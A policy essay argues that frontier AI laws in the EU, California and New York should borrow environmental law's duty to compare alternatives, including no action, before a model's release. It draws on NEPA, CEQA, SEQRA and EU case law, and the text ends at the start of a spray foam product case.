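# The missing analysis of alternatives and no action in frontier AI laws

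## Environmental review and frontier AI laws in outline

An analysis of alternatives compares the expected effects of a proposed action with those of other ways to reach the same end, before a decision is made. It usually includes a no-action alternative, which describes what would happen if the action did not go ahead. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to do this analysis for projects with significant environmental effects. For example, an agency that proposes a dam must also describe what would happen to the valley if the dam were not built.

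The European Union, California and New York have passed newer laws that require a different kind of study. Companies that build frontier models, the highly capable general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, must assess a model's gravest risks and explain how they manage them. None of these laws requires a company to describe what would happen if it didn't release the model, or released it later or more narrowly.

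In an acceptability test, the decision-maker checks whether one option's risk falls below a set limit, as a garage does when it checks a car's brakes against the legal standard. In a comparison of alternatives, the decision-maker compares the effects of several options before choosing, as the car's owner does when she weighs driving over an icy pass tonight against taking the train or leaving in the morning. Driving tonight can be the worst of these options even if the car passes inspection, and it can be the right choice even if the car fails, for example when a passenger needs a hospital.

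### What NEPA requires, and of whom

NEPA binds federal agencies, not private companies. A company's project still comes under review when it needs a federal permit, federal land or substantial federal money, because the agency's decision to grant these is a federal action. For example, a mining company that wants to dig in a national forest has to wait for the Forest Service to finish its study. A company ordinarily needs no federal permission to release an AI model, so there is usually no agency decision to review.

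The full duty applies to major federal actions "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Agencies sort their actions into three levels of review:

- Routine actions, such as repairs to an existing building, usually fall under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that the agency has already found to have no significant effect.
- Where the agency does not know whether the effects will be significant, it writes an environmental assessment. This shorter document ends either in a finding of no significant impact, which closes the review, or in a decision to go further.
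- Where it expects significant effects, it writes an environmental impact statement, which covers the foreseeable effects of the action, the harms that the agency cannot avoid, a reasonable range of alternatives, and the consequences of not acting.

Amendments passed in 2023 limit an assessment to 75 pages and one year, and an impact statement to 150 pages (300 for an extraordinarily complex action) and two years. In 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that had guided all agencies since 1978, so each agency's own procedures now set the details. The statute still requires agencies to study alternatives and no action, and a long line of court decisions has settled the scope of this duty.

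NEPA does not tell the agency which option to pick. In the leading case, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Forest Service had studied a proposed ski resort at Sandy Butte, in a national forest in Washington State, and had decided to issue a permit. Opponents objected that the impact statement contained no complete plan for reducing the harm to wildlife, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Once the Forest Service had done its study properly, he explained, it could lawfully have decided that the skiing was worth the loss of the entire local mule deer herd. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court repeated that the statute is purely procedural and told lower courts to give agencies substantial deference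 on how much to study.

NEPA also carries no fines. People harmed by a decision can sue the agency under general administrative law, and a judge who finds the study inadequate can set the approval aside and send the matter back to the agency. The agency then loses time and has to defend its choice in public, with the alternatives on record. A similar rule for AI would also be modest. The developer would have to write down the other options and their effects, but could then release the model anyway.

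### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counts GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among them. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. For models already on the market by that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission supervises providers through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model,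 and can fine a provider that does not comply.

Article 55 does not specify what an adequate assessment looks like, so the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. Until formal European standards exist, the Act lets providers that sign the Code rely on it to demonstrate compliance. CSET slightly overstates the benefit of signing by describing it as a "presumption of conformity", which the Act reserves for those standards. Providers that decline to sign, as Meta announced it would, have the same statutory duties and must satisfy the Commission by other means.

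A signatory of the Code's Safety and Security chapter must write a safety and security framework, which sets out its general method and the levels of risk it will accept. It must also write a Model Report for each model, justifying to the AI Office its decision to proceed. The public sees at most summaries of these documents, and only under limited conditions.

The Code's test is almost purely one of acceptability. The signatory sets its own risk tiers in advance, estimates the model's risks, and compares the two. CSET argues that setting the tiers first prevents a company from quietly loosening its tolerance just before a launch, although the company chose that tolerance itself. If any systemic risk is unacceptable under the tiers, the signatory must add safeguards and assess again, and it must restrict or withhold the model while the risk remains unacceptable. But once every risk is acceptable,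 the signatory has no duty to consider whether releasing the model three months later, or to fewer users, would be better.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. The act defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This threshold is ten times the EU's. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

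Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

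SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. SB 53 therefore doesn't require developers to address effects on jobs, elections or schools.

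Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only against large frontier developers. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The law is a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the legislature dropped the earlier bill's requirements for annual outside audits and a shutdown capability, as well as its penalties tied to the cost of computing.

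### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill as drafted would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's definitions of frontier model, large frontier developer and catastrophic risk almost word for word and requires the same framework and transparency report.

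The 2025 version of New York's law prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was a statutory test of whether the risk was acceptable. The amendments removed it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Hochul signed them just over three months after she had signed the original law. In both states, the developer now sets its own thresholds and publishes its method. It is liable if it departs from its own framework, misstates what it does, or fails to publish or report what the law requires.

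New York has a more extensive enforcement system than California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) identifies it as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, naming their principal owners, and pay a share of its costs. Failure to file can cost $1,000 a day. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. For breaches of the main duties, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, though Davis Polk (2026) notes that only large developers face these penalties, as in California. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the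 dedicated unit that the Attorney General announced in November 2026 to lead this work.

DIGIT can also make rules, which California's agency cannot, and in doing so it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would serve safety and transparency. Whether that wording covers a comparison of release options is untested, but DIGIT could be asked to try requiring one.

Illinois is the third state with a frontier AI law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that SB 315 adds independent compliance audits to similar requirements.

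### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress could preempt these state laws, meaning displace them by statute, but it has not done so. On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the executive branch's other attempts to curb the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband funds from states whose laws it considers "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation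 would override some state AI laws where the two conflict. None of these is a statute, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain law.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It covers developers who train models above the same 10^26 threshold. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since reworked it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), her 19 November outline would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and that Trahan may go ahead without him in the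 new Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers from January.

The choice between the two versions would determine whether a state could add a duty to compare alternatives. Under the July wording, the bar on new risk-transparency obligations would probably prevent a state from requiring developers to publish such a comparison. Under a floor, a state could require one, provided that whoever applies the federal law accepts the extra duty as more protective. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and her outline leaves open who would decide that.

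## Reasonable alternatives and no action under NEPA

NEPA's original duty on alternatives was five words long. The 1970 text required an impact statement to cover "alternatives to the proposed action", and the courts and the Council on Environmental Quality worked out the rest. Congress rewrote the clause in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. An agency must now study "a reasonable range of alternatives to the proposed agency action", on these terms:

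- The alternatives must be "technically and economically feasible". An agency planning a bridge can leave out a tunnel that the riverbed would not support.
- They must "meet the purpose and need of the proposal", which is the agency's own account of the problem it wants to solve. If the purpose is to get commuters across the river, a ferry counts as an alternative and a riverside park does not.
- For the no-action alternative, the agency must analyse "any negative environmental impacts" of not going ahead. If traffic idles for an hour at the old crossing, the exhaust fumes belong in the statement.

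NEPA's wording on the no-action alternative mentions only the harm of not acting. An environmental impact statement for a bridge over a river would still cover the benefits of not building it, because the agency measures the bridge's effects against the river without a bridge.

Another clause requires agencies to develop alternatives for any proposal that involves "unresolved conflicts concerning alternative uses of available resources", so the shorter environmental assessments often compare options too.

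### The end of the common regulations

In 1978 the Council issued detailed regulations for every agency, in which it called the alternatives section "the heart of the environmental impact statement". Agencies had to evaluate all reasonable alternatives, including some outside their powers, and briefly explain why they had dropped any others. They also had to include no action as an alternative and describe each option in enough detail for readers to compare them.

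*The Price of Speed* (Xuereb, 2026) describes how these rules ended. In November 2024, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., wrote that the Council had never had the power to bind other agencies. An executive order then directed the Council to rescind the regulations. The Council did so through an interim rule in February 2025 and made that rule final in January 2026.

Agencies began publishing their own replacements in mid-2025. The Energy and Interior Departments moved most of their procedures out of the Code of Federal Regulations and into handbooks, which they can revise more easily. The statute still sets the minimum, but it requires a reasonable range of alternatives, while the 1978 rules required all reasonable ones. It also doesn't mention alternatives outside the agency's powers.

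Congress has since changed the pace of reviews more than their content. A July 2025 law lets a project's sponsor pay 125 percent of a review's expected cost to have it done faster. The SPEED Act, a bill to streamline reviews further, passed the House 221 to 196 in December 2025 but had stalled in the Senate when Xuereb wrote in spring 2026.

### How the stated purpose fixes the list

An option counts as an alternative only if it serves the purpose of the proposed action, so whoever writes the statement of purpose largely decides which options the agency will compare. Courts have disagreed for fifty years about how much freedom an agency should have in writing that statement.

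In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Morton* (1972), an appeals court took a broad view of the alternatives an agency must analyse. President Richard Nixon had called for more offshore oil leasing to help with an energy shortage, and the Interior Department proposed a sale of leases off Louisiana. According to the case digest *Major NEPA Cases*, the department's environmental impact statement dealt adequately with the sale's environmental impacts. But it didn't analyse the effects of ending oil import quotas, which Interior had no power to change. The court held that the statement should have included this analysis because the sale was part of a national energy plan, and because the President and Congress, who could change the quotas, would also read the statement. The court allowed Interior to leave out remote possibilities, such as energy sources that would not be ready in time.

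In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court limited the alternatives an agency must consider. A local group had argued that regulators should have weighed energy conservation before licensing two reactors at Midland, Michigan. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that an agency need not cover "every alternative device and thought conceivable by the mind of man". Conservation was then a new and vague idea, and people who wanted the agency to study it had to explain it well enough for the agency to do so.

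Neither case settled what an agency must do when a private applicant has already chosen a plan. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), the freight carrier Burlington Air Express planned to move its hub from Fort Wayne, Indiana, to Toledo, Ohio. The Federal Aviation Administration had to approve the airport expansion this required. The agency defined its goal as helping to launch a cargo hub in Toledo, and its statement compared only two options in depth, approving the expansion and doing nothing. Judge Clarence Thomas upheld this approach. He warned that an agency may not define its goals so narrowly that the statement becomes "a foreordained formality", but he thought the FAA could reasonably defer to the carrier's and the city's choice of site. Judge James Buckley dissented on this point, objecting that the agency had simply accepted the applicant's claim that only Toledo would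 work.

Six years later, another appeals court took Buckley's side. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply water to itself and a neighbouring water district. The Army Corps of Engineers defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, so it never studied giving each its own. In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the court threw out the Corps's permit for the dam. An easy way around NEPA, the court wrote, is "to contrive a purpose so slender" that it excludes competing alternatives from consideration.

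The two rulings are hard to reconcile. A purpose of "more air-cargo capacity in the Midwest" would have brought Fort Wayne and several other airports into the Toledo study, while "a cargo hub in Toledo" left approval of the Toledo hub as the only option besides no action. The same problem would arise under any similar rule for AI. A developer that states its purpose as "to release this model to the public in March" has excluded a later or narrower release before the analysis begins. If the purpose is to help hospitals read scans, releasing the model only to hospitals becomes a reasonable alternative.

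### Two meanings of no action

When an agency revises a plan already in effect, "no action" means continuing present management. For a national forest with a ten-year-old logging plan, the no-action alternative is to keep logging at the current rate, and the agency compares the new plan with that.

For a proposed project, no action means the project does not go ahead. The agency then has to work out what people would do instead. If it refuses permission for a railway to a mine, the mine's owner may build a road and send the ore by truck, and the trucks' exhaust is part of the no-action alternative. Courts have also had to decide when coal or oil from rival producers would replace a blocked supply.

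The choice of no-action baseline can decide whether a project goes ahead, as a border station on the Rio Grande shows. The US Customs Service wanted new import docks near an international bridge, and the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, studied six designs costing between $27 million and $54 million, along with no action. McGinty (1998), in *Testimony of Kathleen A. McGinty*, told Congress that the agency's analysts found trucks were queuing because the station had too few inspectors, not too few docks. Instead of assuming that the border would stay as it was, the analysts counted other facilities already planned or under construction nearby. They then saw no need for the new docks until at least 2020, and the agency chose no action.

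### Review before commitment

Comparing alternatives has little value once the agency has committed to a project. NEPA reflects this by requiring the statement to list any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources that the project would involve. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the first major NEPA ruling, the Commission wanted to put off environmental review of some half-built nuclear plants until they were ready for an operating licence. The appeals court objected that changes to a finished plant would cost so much that few real options would remain.

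A promise can commit an agency to a course of action as firmly as starting construction can. In 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration agreed in writing to support the Makah Tribe's request for a whaling quota before it wrote its environmental assessment. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court set the assessment aside and told the agency to start again, because officials who had already pledged their support could not weigh the options freely.

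Most reviews that start too late never reach a judge. The Council on Environmental Quality's *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a study for the law's 25th anniversary, found that agencies and companies usually begin planning long before they begin the review, and have often ruled out strategic choices by the time it starts. For example, an agency may carefully compare three routes for a motorway after it has decided against a railway. AI developers could easily do the same, for instance by comparing release dates after they have promised one to customers.

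### Judicial scrutiny after *Seven County*

In *Seven County*, the Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Its impact statement was more than 3,600 pages long. The appeals court still found it inadequate, because the Board had not fully analysed the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0 in May 2025. Four justices joined Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion, and the other three agreed with the result in a separate opinion.

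The opinion applies to alternatives as well as effects. Kavanaugh wrote that courts should defer to the many choices an agency makes about how widely and deeply to assess "feasible alternatives", if those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". He added that a court need not overturn a project's approval because of a flawed environmental impact statement, unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study.

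*Seven County* did not overrule *Simmons*, so a judge can still reject a project purpose defined so narrowly that only one alternative fits it. But a challenger now has to show that the agency's list of alternatives was unreasonable, and may also have to show that a better list could have changed the decision. Xuereb argues that the Supreme Court has read NEPA narrowly since the 1970s, but that its tone changed in *Seven County*, where the majority openly described the law as an obstacle to building. A legislature that copied NEPA's wording today would adopt a duty that judges enforce lightly.

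### The tritium reactor

Defenders of NEPA often cite a decision about nuclear weapons. Every US warhead needs tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that decays by about 5.5 percent a year, so the Energy Department has to keep replacing it. The department's last working source, the K reactor at Savannah River in South Carolina, shut down in 1988 for safety work. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *Tritium Production Requirements*, the department began an impact statement in 1989 to compare new reactor technologies. It expected to pick two technologies and build a reactor at each of two sites.

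The Cold War ended before the department finished. In 1992 the Energy Secretary, Admiral James Watkins, told the House Armed Services Committee "thank God for NEPA", because there had been so much pressure to choose a technology that "would have been wrong for the country". The Council on Environmental Quality printed the remark in its 1997 study, and the Council's chair, McGinty, repeated it to Congress a year later.

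The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision* (1995) instead attributes the delay to cuts in the nuclear stockpile, which President George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September 1991. The cuts made new facilities less urgent, and on 1 November the department postponed its choice of reactor and made it part of a wider review of the weapons complex. On this account, NEPA played a smaller part in the delay. The unfinished NEPA review probably helped keep the department from committing itself before the cuts came, which fits what Watkins said about pressure.

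Watkins was less cautious about the K reactor. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Restart of Reactor That Makes Tritium* reported in April 1992 that he expected to approve its restart within weeks. The safety work had cost nearly $1 billion, and tritium from retired weapons was expected to last until 2005. His successor, Hazel O'Leary, cancelled the restart.

The department's next impact statement is better evidence for the value of comparing alternatives. It covered four technologies for a new plant, five possible sites, the use of existing commercial reactors, and no action. Under no action, the tritium would decay until the department could no longer supply the stockpile. In the March 1995 draft, the department wrote that commercial reactors were not a reasonable long-term source, because of concerns about using civilian plants for military purposes. Members of the public and other agencies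 replied that using these reactors could be the cheapest option. In August, the department reopened the comment period for 21 days and proposed to treat commercial reactors as a reasonable alternative.

In December 1995 the Department of Energy decided to develop two options for making tritium, a commercial reactor and a particle accelerator, and to choose between them within three years. In May 1999 it made its final decision to use existing reactors owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company (Department of Energy, 1999). The department's draft had ruled out this option four years earlier.

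The Environmental Law Institute credits the final choice with saving billions of dollars in construction costs compared with the plans of a decade before. But much of that saving must come from the smaller stockpile. By 1995 the department was planning for a steady supply three-sixteenths as large as its earlier goal, so it would have needed less new capacity whatever it had chosen.

### Whether alternatives change decisions

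The Council's 1997 study is the broadest assessment of NEPA discussed here. Council staff surveyed citizens, businesses and academics, met with campaign groups, and consulted members of Congress, federal agencies and some of the law's drafters. The Environmental Protection Agency surveyed state governments, mainly New York, Washington and California. In all, the study drew on 11 groups of participants, including critics of the law.

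This design could show what experienced people thought of NEPA, but not how often comparing alternatives had changed a decision, because the Council did not sample projects and check each original proposal against what the agency finally approved. The Council also had an interest in the answer, since it oversees the law. It called NEPA a success, which makes its criticisms more convincing. Many of the federal officials responsible for NEPA reported that their agencies still treated impact statements as a compliance exercise. The Council concluded that agencies had spent millions of dollars and years of work on "documents that have little effect on decision-making".

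The other evidence comes from individual cases, which supporters have mostly picked because they turned out well. Some are convincing. Xuereb describes a plan to introduce non-native oysters into Chesapeake Bay. In 2009 a retired test pilot found mathematical errors in the 1,500-page draft, which had understated the risk by several orders of magnitude. The agencies corrected the analysis and decided against the plan, and Maryland and Virginia worked on restoring native oysters.

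In other cases it is harder to say what NEPA contributed. In Utah, regulators approved a mining company's plan to leave nearly 16 million tons of radioactive waste beside the Colorado River. Opponents sued, the company went bankrupt, and the Energy Department took over the site. The department recommended moving the waste in its 2005 impact statement, and by 2023 contractors had moved more than 14 million tons. The comparison of alternatives supported a better choice, but the bankruptcy had also changed who made the decision. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, reviewers noticed that a draft had omitted the danger of wildfire, and the laboratory began clearing trees before a large fire arrived. Public review clearly helped there, though nobody had chosen a different option.

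NEPA's requirement to consider alternatives has sometimes failed too. Connecticut's transport department spent 12 years on a NEPA review of a new expressway and kept its preferred route, which would have filled 77 acres of wetland. The Army Corps of Engineers stopped the project in 1989 by refusing a separate wetlands permit, partly because the state could widen the existing road instead. The permit rules let the Corps insist on an alternative, which the state's planners had only been required to consider under NEPA.

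These cases show that a comparison can change a decision, most clearly when an outsider can correct the analysis or add an option. They give no reliable estimate of how often this happens.

### Length, delay and lawsuits

Impact statements are long and slow to produce. The 1978 regulations normally limited them to 150 pages, but by the Council's count, final statements published between 2013 and 2018 averaged 661 pages. Xuereb collects the main figures on time and litigation. Most come from John Ruple and Kayla Race's 2020 study of 1,499 federal court cases, but the share of impact-statement projects that end up in court comes from the consulting firm McKinsey.

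| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| NEPA documents that agencies prepare each year | about 51,000 |
| Impact statements among them | about 513, of which 239 are final |
| NEPA lawsuits filed each year | about 115 |
| Lawsuits as a share of all NEPA documents | 0.22 percent |
| Projects with an impact statement that face a lawsuit | about 30 percent |
| Cases that the government loses | about 18 percent |
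| Average time to complete an impact statement | 4.5 years |
| Average length of a lawsuit | 23 months |

The 0.22 percent that supporters quote and the 30 percent that critics quote can both be right, because most NEPA documents are short assessments of minor projects that nobody is likely to challenge. If 30 percent of the 239 final statements led to a lawsuit, there would be about 70 cases a year, well over half of the total. Lawsuits are therefore rare overall but common for large projects, the ones critics care about. The 18 percent also understates the burden on developers, who have to wait for the ruling even when the government wins.

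Critics add that the fear of a lawsuit leads agencies to write longer documents to protect themselves in court, or to agree to expensive concessions. Planners of Boston's Big Dig highway project signed more than 1,500 agreements to reduce its side effects, partly to avoid being sued. The project cost nearly $15 billion, against an early estimate of $2.6 billion, and by one estimate the agreements accounted for up to half of the cost.

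*Redesigning NEPA Regulation to Unleash American Energy*, a policy proposal written to support the Trump administration's energy programme, argues that much NEPA review is wasted on harmless projects. It reports that 95 to 99 percent of environmental assessments end in a finding of no significant impact, and proposes exempting any type of project for which more than 70 percent of past assessments ended that way. But the high rate doesn't prove that the assessments were pointless, because agencies often reach this finding only after changing the project to reduce its harm. An exemption would give them less reason to make those changes.

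Xuereb replies that agencies write impact statements for the largest and most disputed projects, which would be slow under any system. This is partly true, but it doesn't explain why similar projects take such different amounts of time. The Council on Environmental Quality reports that Pennsylvania cut environmental approval times on three highway projects by nearly 70 percent, from an average of 5.6 years, and saved $119 million by bringing the agencies together early. The state's planners still had to study alternatives, so poor coordination probably causes a good part of the delay elsewhere.

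The charge that agencies study token alternatives is harder to answer. An official who has already made up her mind can make her preferred plan look like a sensible compromise by placing it between one option that costs too much and another that achieves too little. The page and time limits of 2023 do not address this, and *Seven County* makes the practice harder to challenge in court. The usual defence is that the agency must publish its list of alternatives, so other people can point out what is missing. This worked in the tritium case, where the department had to answer commenters' objections to its published draft before it could decide. A company that compared its options in a confidential report would face no such objections.

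## Private companies that must already compare alternatives

California, New York and the EU all make private companies take part in comparing alternatives in other fields, and had done so for years before they wrote their AI rules. NEPA binds federal agencies, but these requirements reach companies, even though a company usually has one product that it wants to sell and can't choose between a road and a railway as a transport department can.

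Some companies' plans must be compared with alternatives because they need a public body's approval, for example to build a hotel on the coast. Other companies must compare alternatives because of what they make or sell. Releasing an AI model is closer to selling a product, since ordinarily no public body has to approve the release.

### Building permits in California

The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 (CEQA) requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. In *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors* (1972), the state Supreme Court applied the act to condominiums and shops that a private developer wanted to build at Mammoth Lakes, because the developer needed a county permit. Many agencies had assumed that the act covered only public works.

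The court added in a footnote that an agency should not approve a project if a feasible alternative is available. *CEQA's Substantive Mandate Clouded by Appellate Court* (2011) recounts that the legislature wrote this into the statute in 1976. Under *Public Resources Code section 21002*, agencies "should not approve projects as proposed" if a feasible alternative would substantially lessen the projects' significant effects. NEPA has no such rule. A California agency can still approve a harmful project, but it must first find that the better alternatives are infeasible and explain why the project's benefits outweigh the remaining harm.

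The state's guidelines also define alternatives more loosely than NEPA does. An alternative has to achieve only "most of the basic objectives of the project" (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 14 § 15126.6*). A hotel with half the rooms can therefore qualify even if it would earn its owner less.

The same guideline requires the agency to consider a "no project" alternative by describing what would probably happen if it refused approval, including "predictable actions by others". If the owner of a field would respond to a refused warehouse by proposing a truck depot, the agency should say so in its report. If "no project" is the least harmful option, the agency must also name the least harmful of the other alternatives.

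In practice, the list of alternatives is often short. In *Mann v. Community Redevelopment Agency*, a dispute over a private commercial development called Cloverleaf, the 1989 report compared the plan with four alternatives: no project, offices with a food court, a research building, and a larger area of shops.

Courts check whether an agency has just accepted the company's word. The hardware chain Lowe's wanted to build a large store in San Jose on the site of Building 025, a historic IBM laboratory. The city rejected a smaller store that would have left the laboratory standing. The trial judge found no substantial evidence for that rejection, and the appeal court agreed (California Courts of Appeal, 2006). An AI developer might similarly claim that a narrower release would make its model uncompetitive. If California's approach to buildings applied to AI, the developer would need evidence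 for that claim.

The protection is limited because agencies judge feasibility twice. An alternative only has to be potentially feasible to be included in the report, but the agency can later reject it on broader grounds. CP&DR's *City Permitted To Reject Potentially Feasible Project Alternatives* (2009) describes a ruling that let a city do this.

A beachfront hotel near Santa Barbara shows that comparing alternatives can delay a project for years and change little. The county approved the hotel without studying other sites, and a court set the approval aside in 1988. The county then wrote a supplementary report that considered a second property, Santa Barbara Shores, and approved the original site again. In *Citizens of Goleta Valley v. Board of Supervisors* (1990), the state Supreme Court upheld that decision. A resort opened on the original site in 2000.

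Cases like this have led California to narrow the duty. Under SB 131, a June 2025 law, if a housing project misses a CEQA exemption because of a single condition, the agency has to study only the effects of that condition, and its report need not discuss alternatives. Legal Planet's *Reforming CEQA Part 3* (2026) suggests going further and letting private builders skip the study of other sites where a local plan has already found the area suitable. No fixed rule settles how many alternatives are enough, and opponents can use that uncertainty in court. A rule for AI could avoid some of this uncertainty by listing the release options that every developer must compare.

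### New York's list of alternatives

New York's State Environmental Quality Review Act of 1975 (SEQRA) lets either the applicant or the agency draft the impact statement, and the agency then decides whether to approve the project. The state regulation, 6 NYCRR 617.9(b)(5), always requires a no-action alternative and suggests others, such as a different site, technology, scale, timing or use. The last three apply easily to AI, since a delayed release changes the timing and a restricted release changes the scale or use.

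The alternatives must also be realistic for the company. Under the CEQR Technical Manual's *Alternatives* (2025), New York City's guide to these reviews, an option's feasibility depends on "the objectives and capabilities of the project sponsor". A private applicant may limit alternative sites to land it owns or has an option to buy. An earlier edition, the CEQR Technical Manual's *Alternatives* (2001), explains that applicants might not own any other site. By the same reasoning, a developer that can't check its customers' identities might not have to study releasing its model only to verified biologists.

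The comparison can still include a rival's project. In *Webster Associates v. Town of Webster*, opponents complained that a shopping mall developer had considered only its own site in its draft statement. The developer added a competing mall as an alternative in the final statement.

New York's no-action alternative covers both good and bad effects. In *SEQRA EIS*, the law firm Cuddy & Feder advises applicants to explain what the public would lose without the project. If nobody builds on a contaminated lot, for example, the contamination may stay there indefinitely. AI developers would make a similar argument about medical or scientific uses of an unreleased model.

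As in California, the comparison legally constrains agencies' decisions. The statute requires them to choose alternatives that minimise environmental harm as far as practicable, consistent with social and economic considerations.

### The EU's environmental assessments

The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive covers large public and private projects, such as refineries and motorways. The developer, which can be a company or a public body, writes an environmental report, and a national or local authority judges it. Article 5(1)(d) requires the report to describe the reasonable alternatives that the developer studied and the main reasons for its choice. Annex IV requires the report to compare the alternatives' environmental effects and to outline how the local environment would probably change without the project.

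Article 5(1)(d) covers only alternatives "studied by the developer", so a company can shorten its report by studying fewer. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in *Holohan v An Bord Pleanála* (2018), a case about a ring road in Kilkenny, Ireland, by holding that the report must cover the main alternatives the developer studied, even those it rejected early. Under a similar rule for AI, a company whose executives had seriously discussed a three-month delay would have to disclose that option and explain why they rejected it.

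The baseline is also narrower than California's. Annex IV covers "natural changes" without the project, such as the further erosion of a beach, but not what competitors would do. The authority must take the report into account, but the directive does not require it to choose the least harmful option.

### How California's product rules work

California's Safer Consumer Products programme, which began in 2013, puts the duty to compare alternatives directly on manufacturers. The state's Department of Toxic Substances Control (DTSC) first lists a "priority product", a type of product that contains a particular hazardous chemical, such as paint stripper with methylene chloride. A manufacturer can then remove the chemical, replace it, or stop selling the product in California, according to DTSC's *6PPD in Tires Attachment to Form 399* (2022). Otherwise it must analyse alternatives, and it can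 keep selling the product while it does so.

The manufacturer normally does the analysis in two stages, and DTSC reviews its report after each one, so there are four steps:

1. The manufacturer screens a wide range of alternatives. In USTMA's *6PPD Stage 1 Alternatives Analysis Report*, the US Tire Manufacturers Association describes the task as finding potentially safer options that also work and are technically feasible.
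2. DTSC reviews this first report. It can send the report back as deficient or accept it and let the manufacturer continue.
3. The manufacturer compares the remaining options in depth, including their economic effects, and either selects one or keeps the original product.
4. DTSC reviews the final report and decides what the manufacturer must do. It can require anything from a warning label to an end to sales.

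A manufacturer that finds no workable alternative at the screening stage can file a shorter, "abridged" analysis. It must then give users safety information and pay for or carry out research into a safer product. These duties give companies a reason not to dismiss every alternative too quickly.

### The spray foam case

Builders use spray polyurethane foam to insulate walls and roofs. Installers mix two liquids on site, one of which contains MDI, a chemical that can cause asthma until the foam hardens. In March 2014, DTSC proposed listing the foam, and it completed the listing in July 2018.

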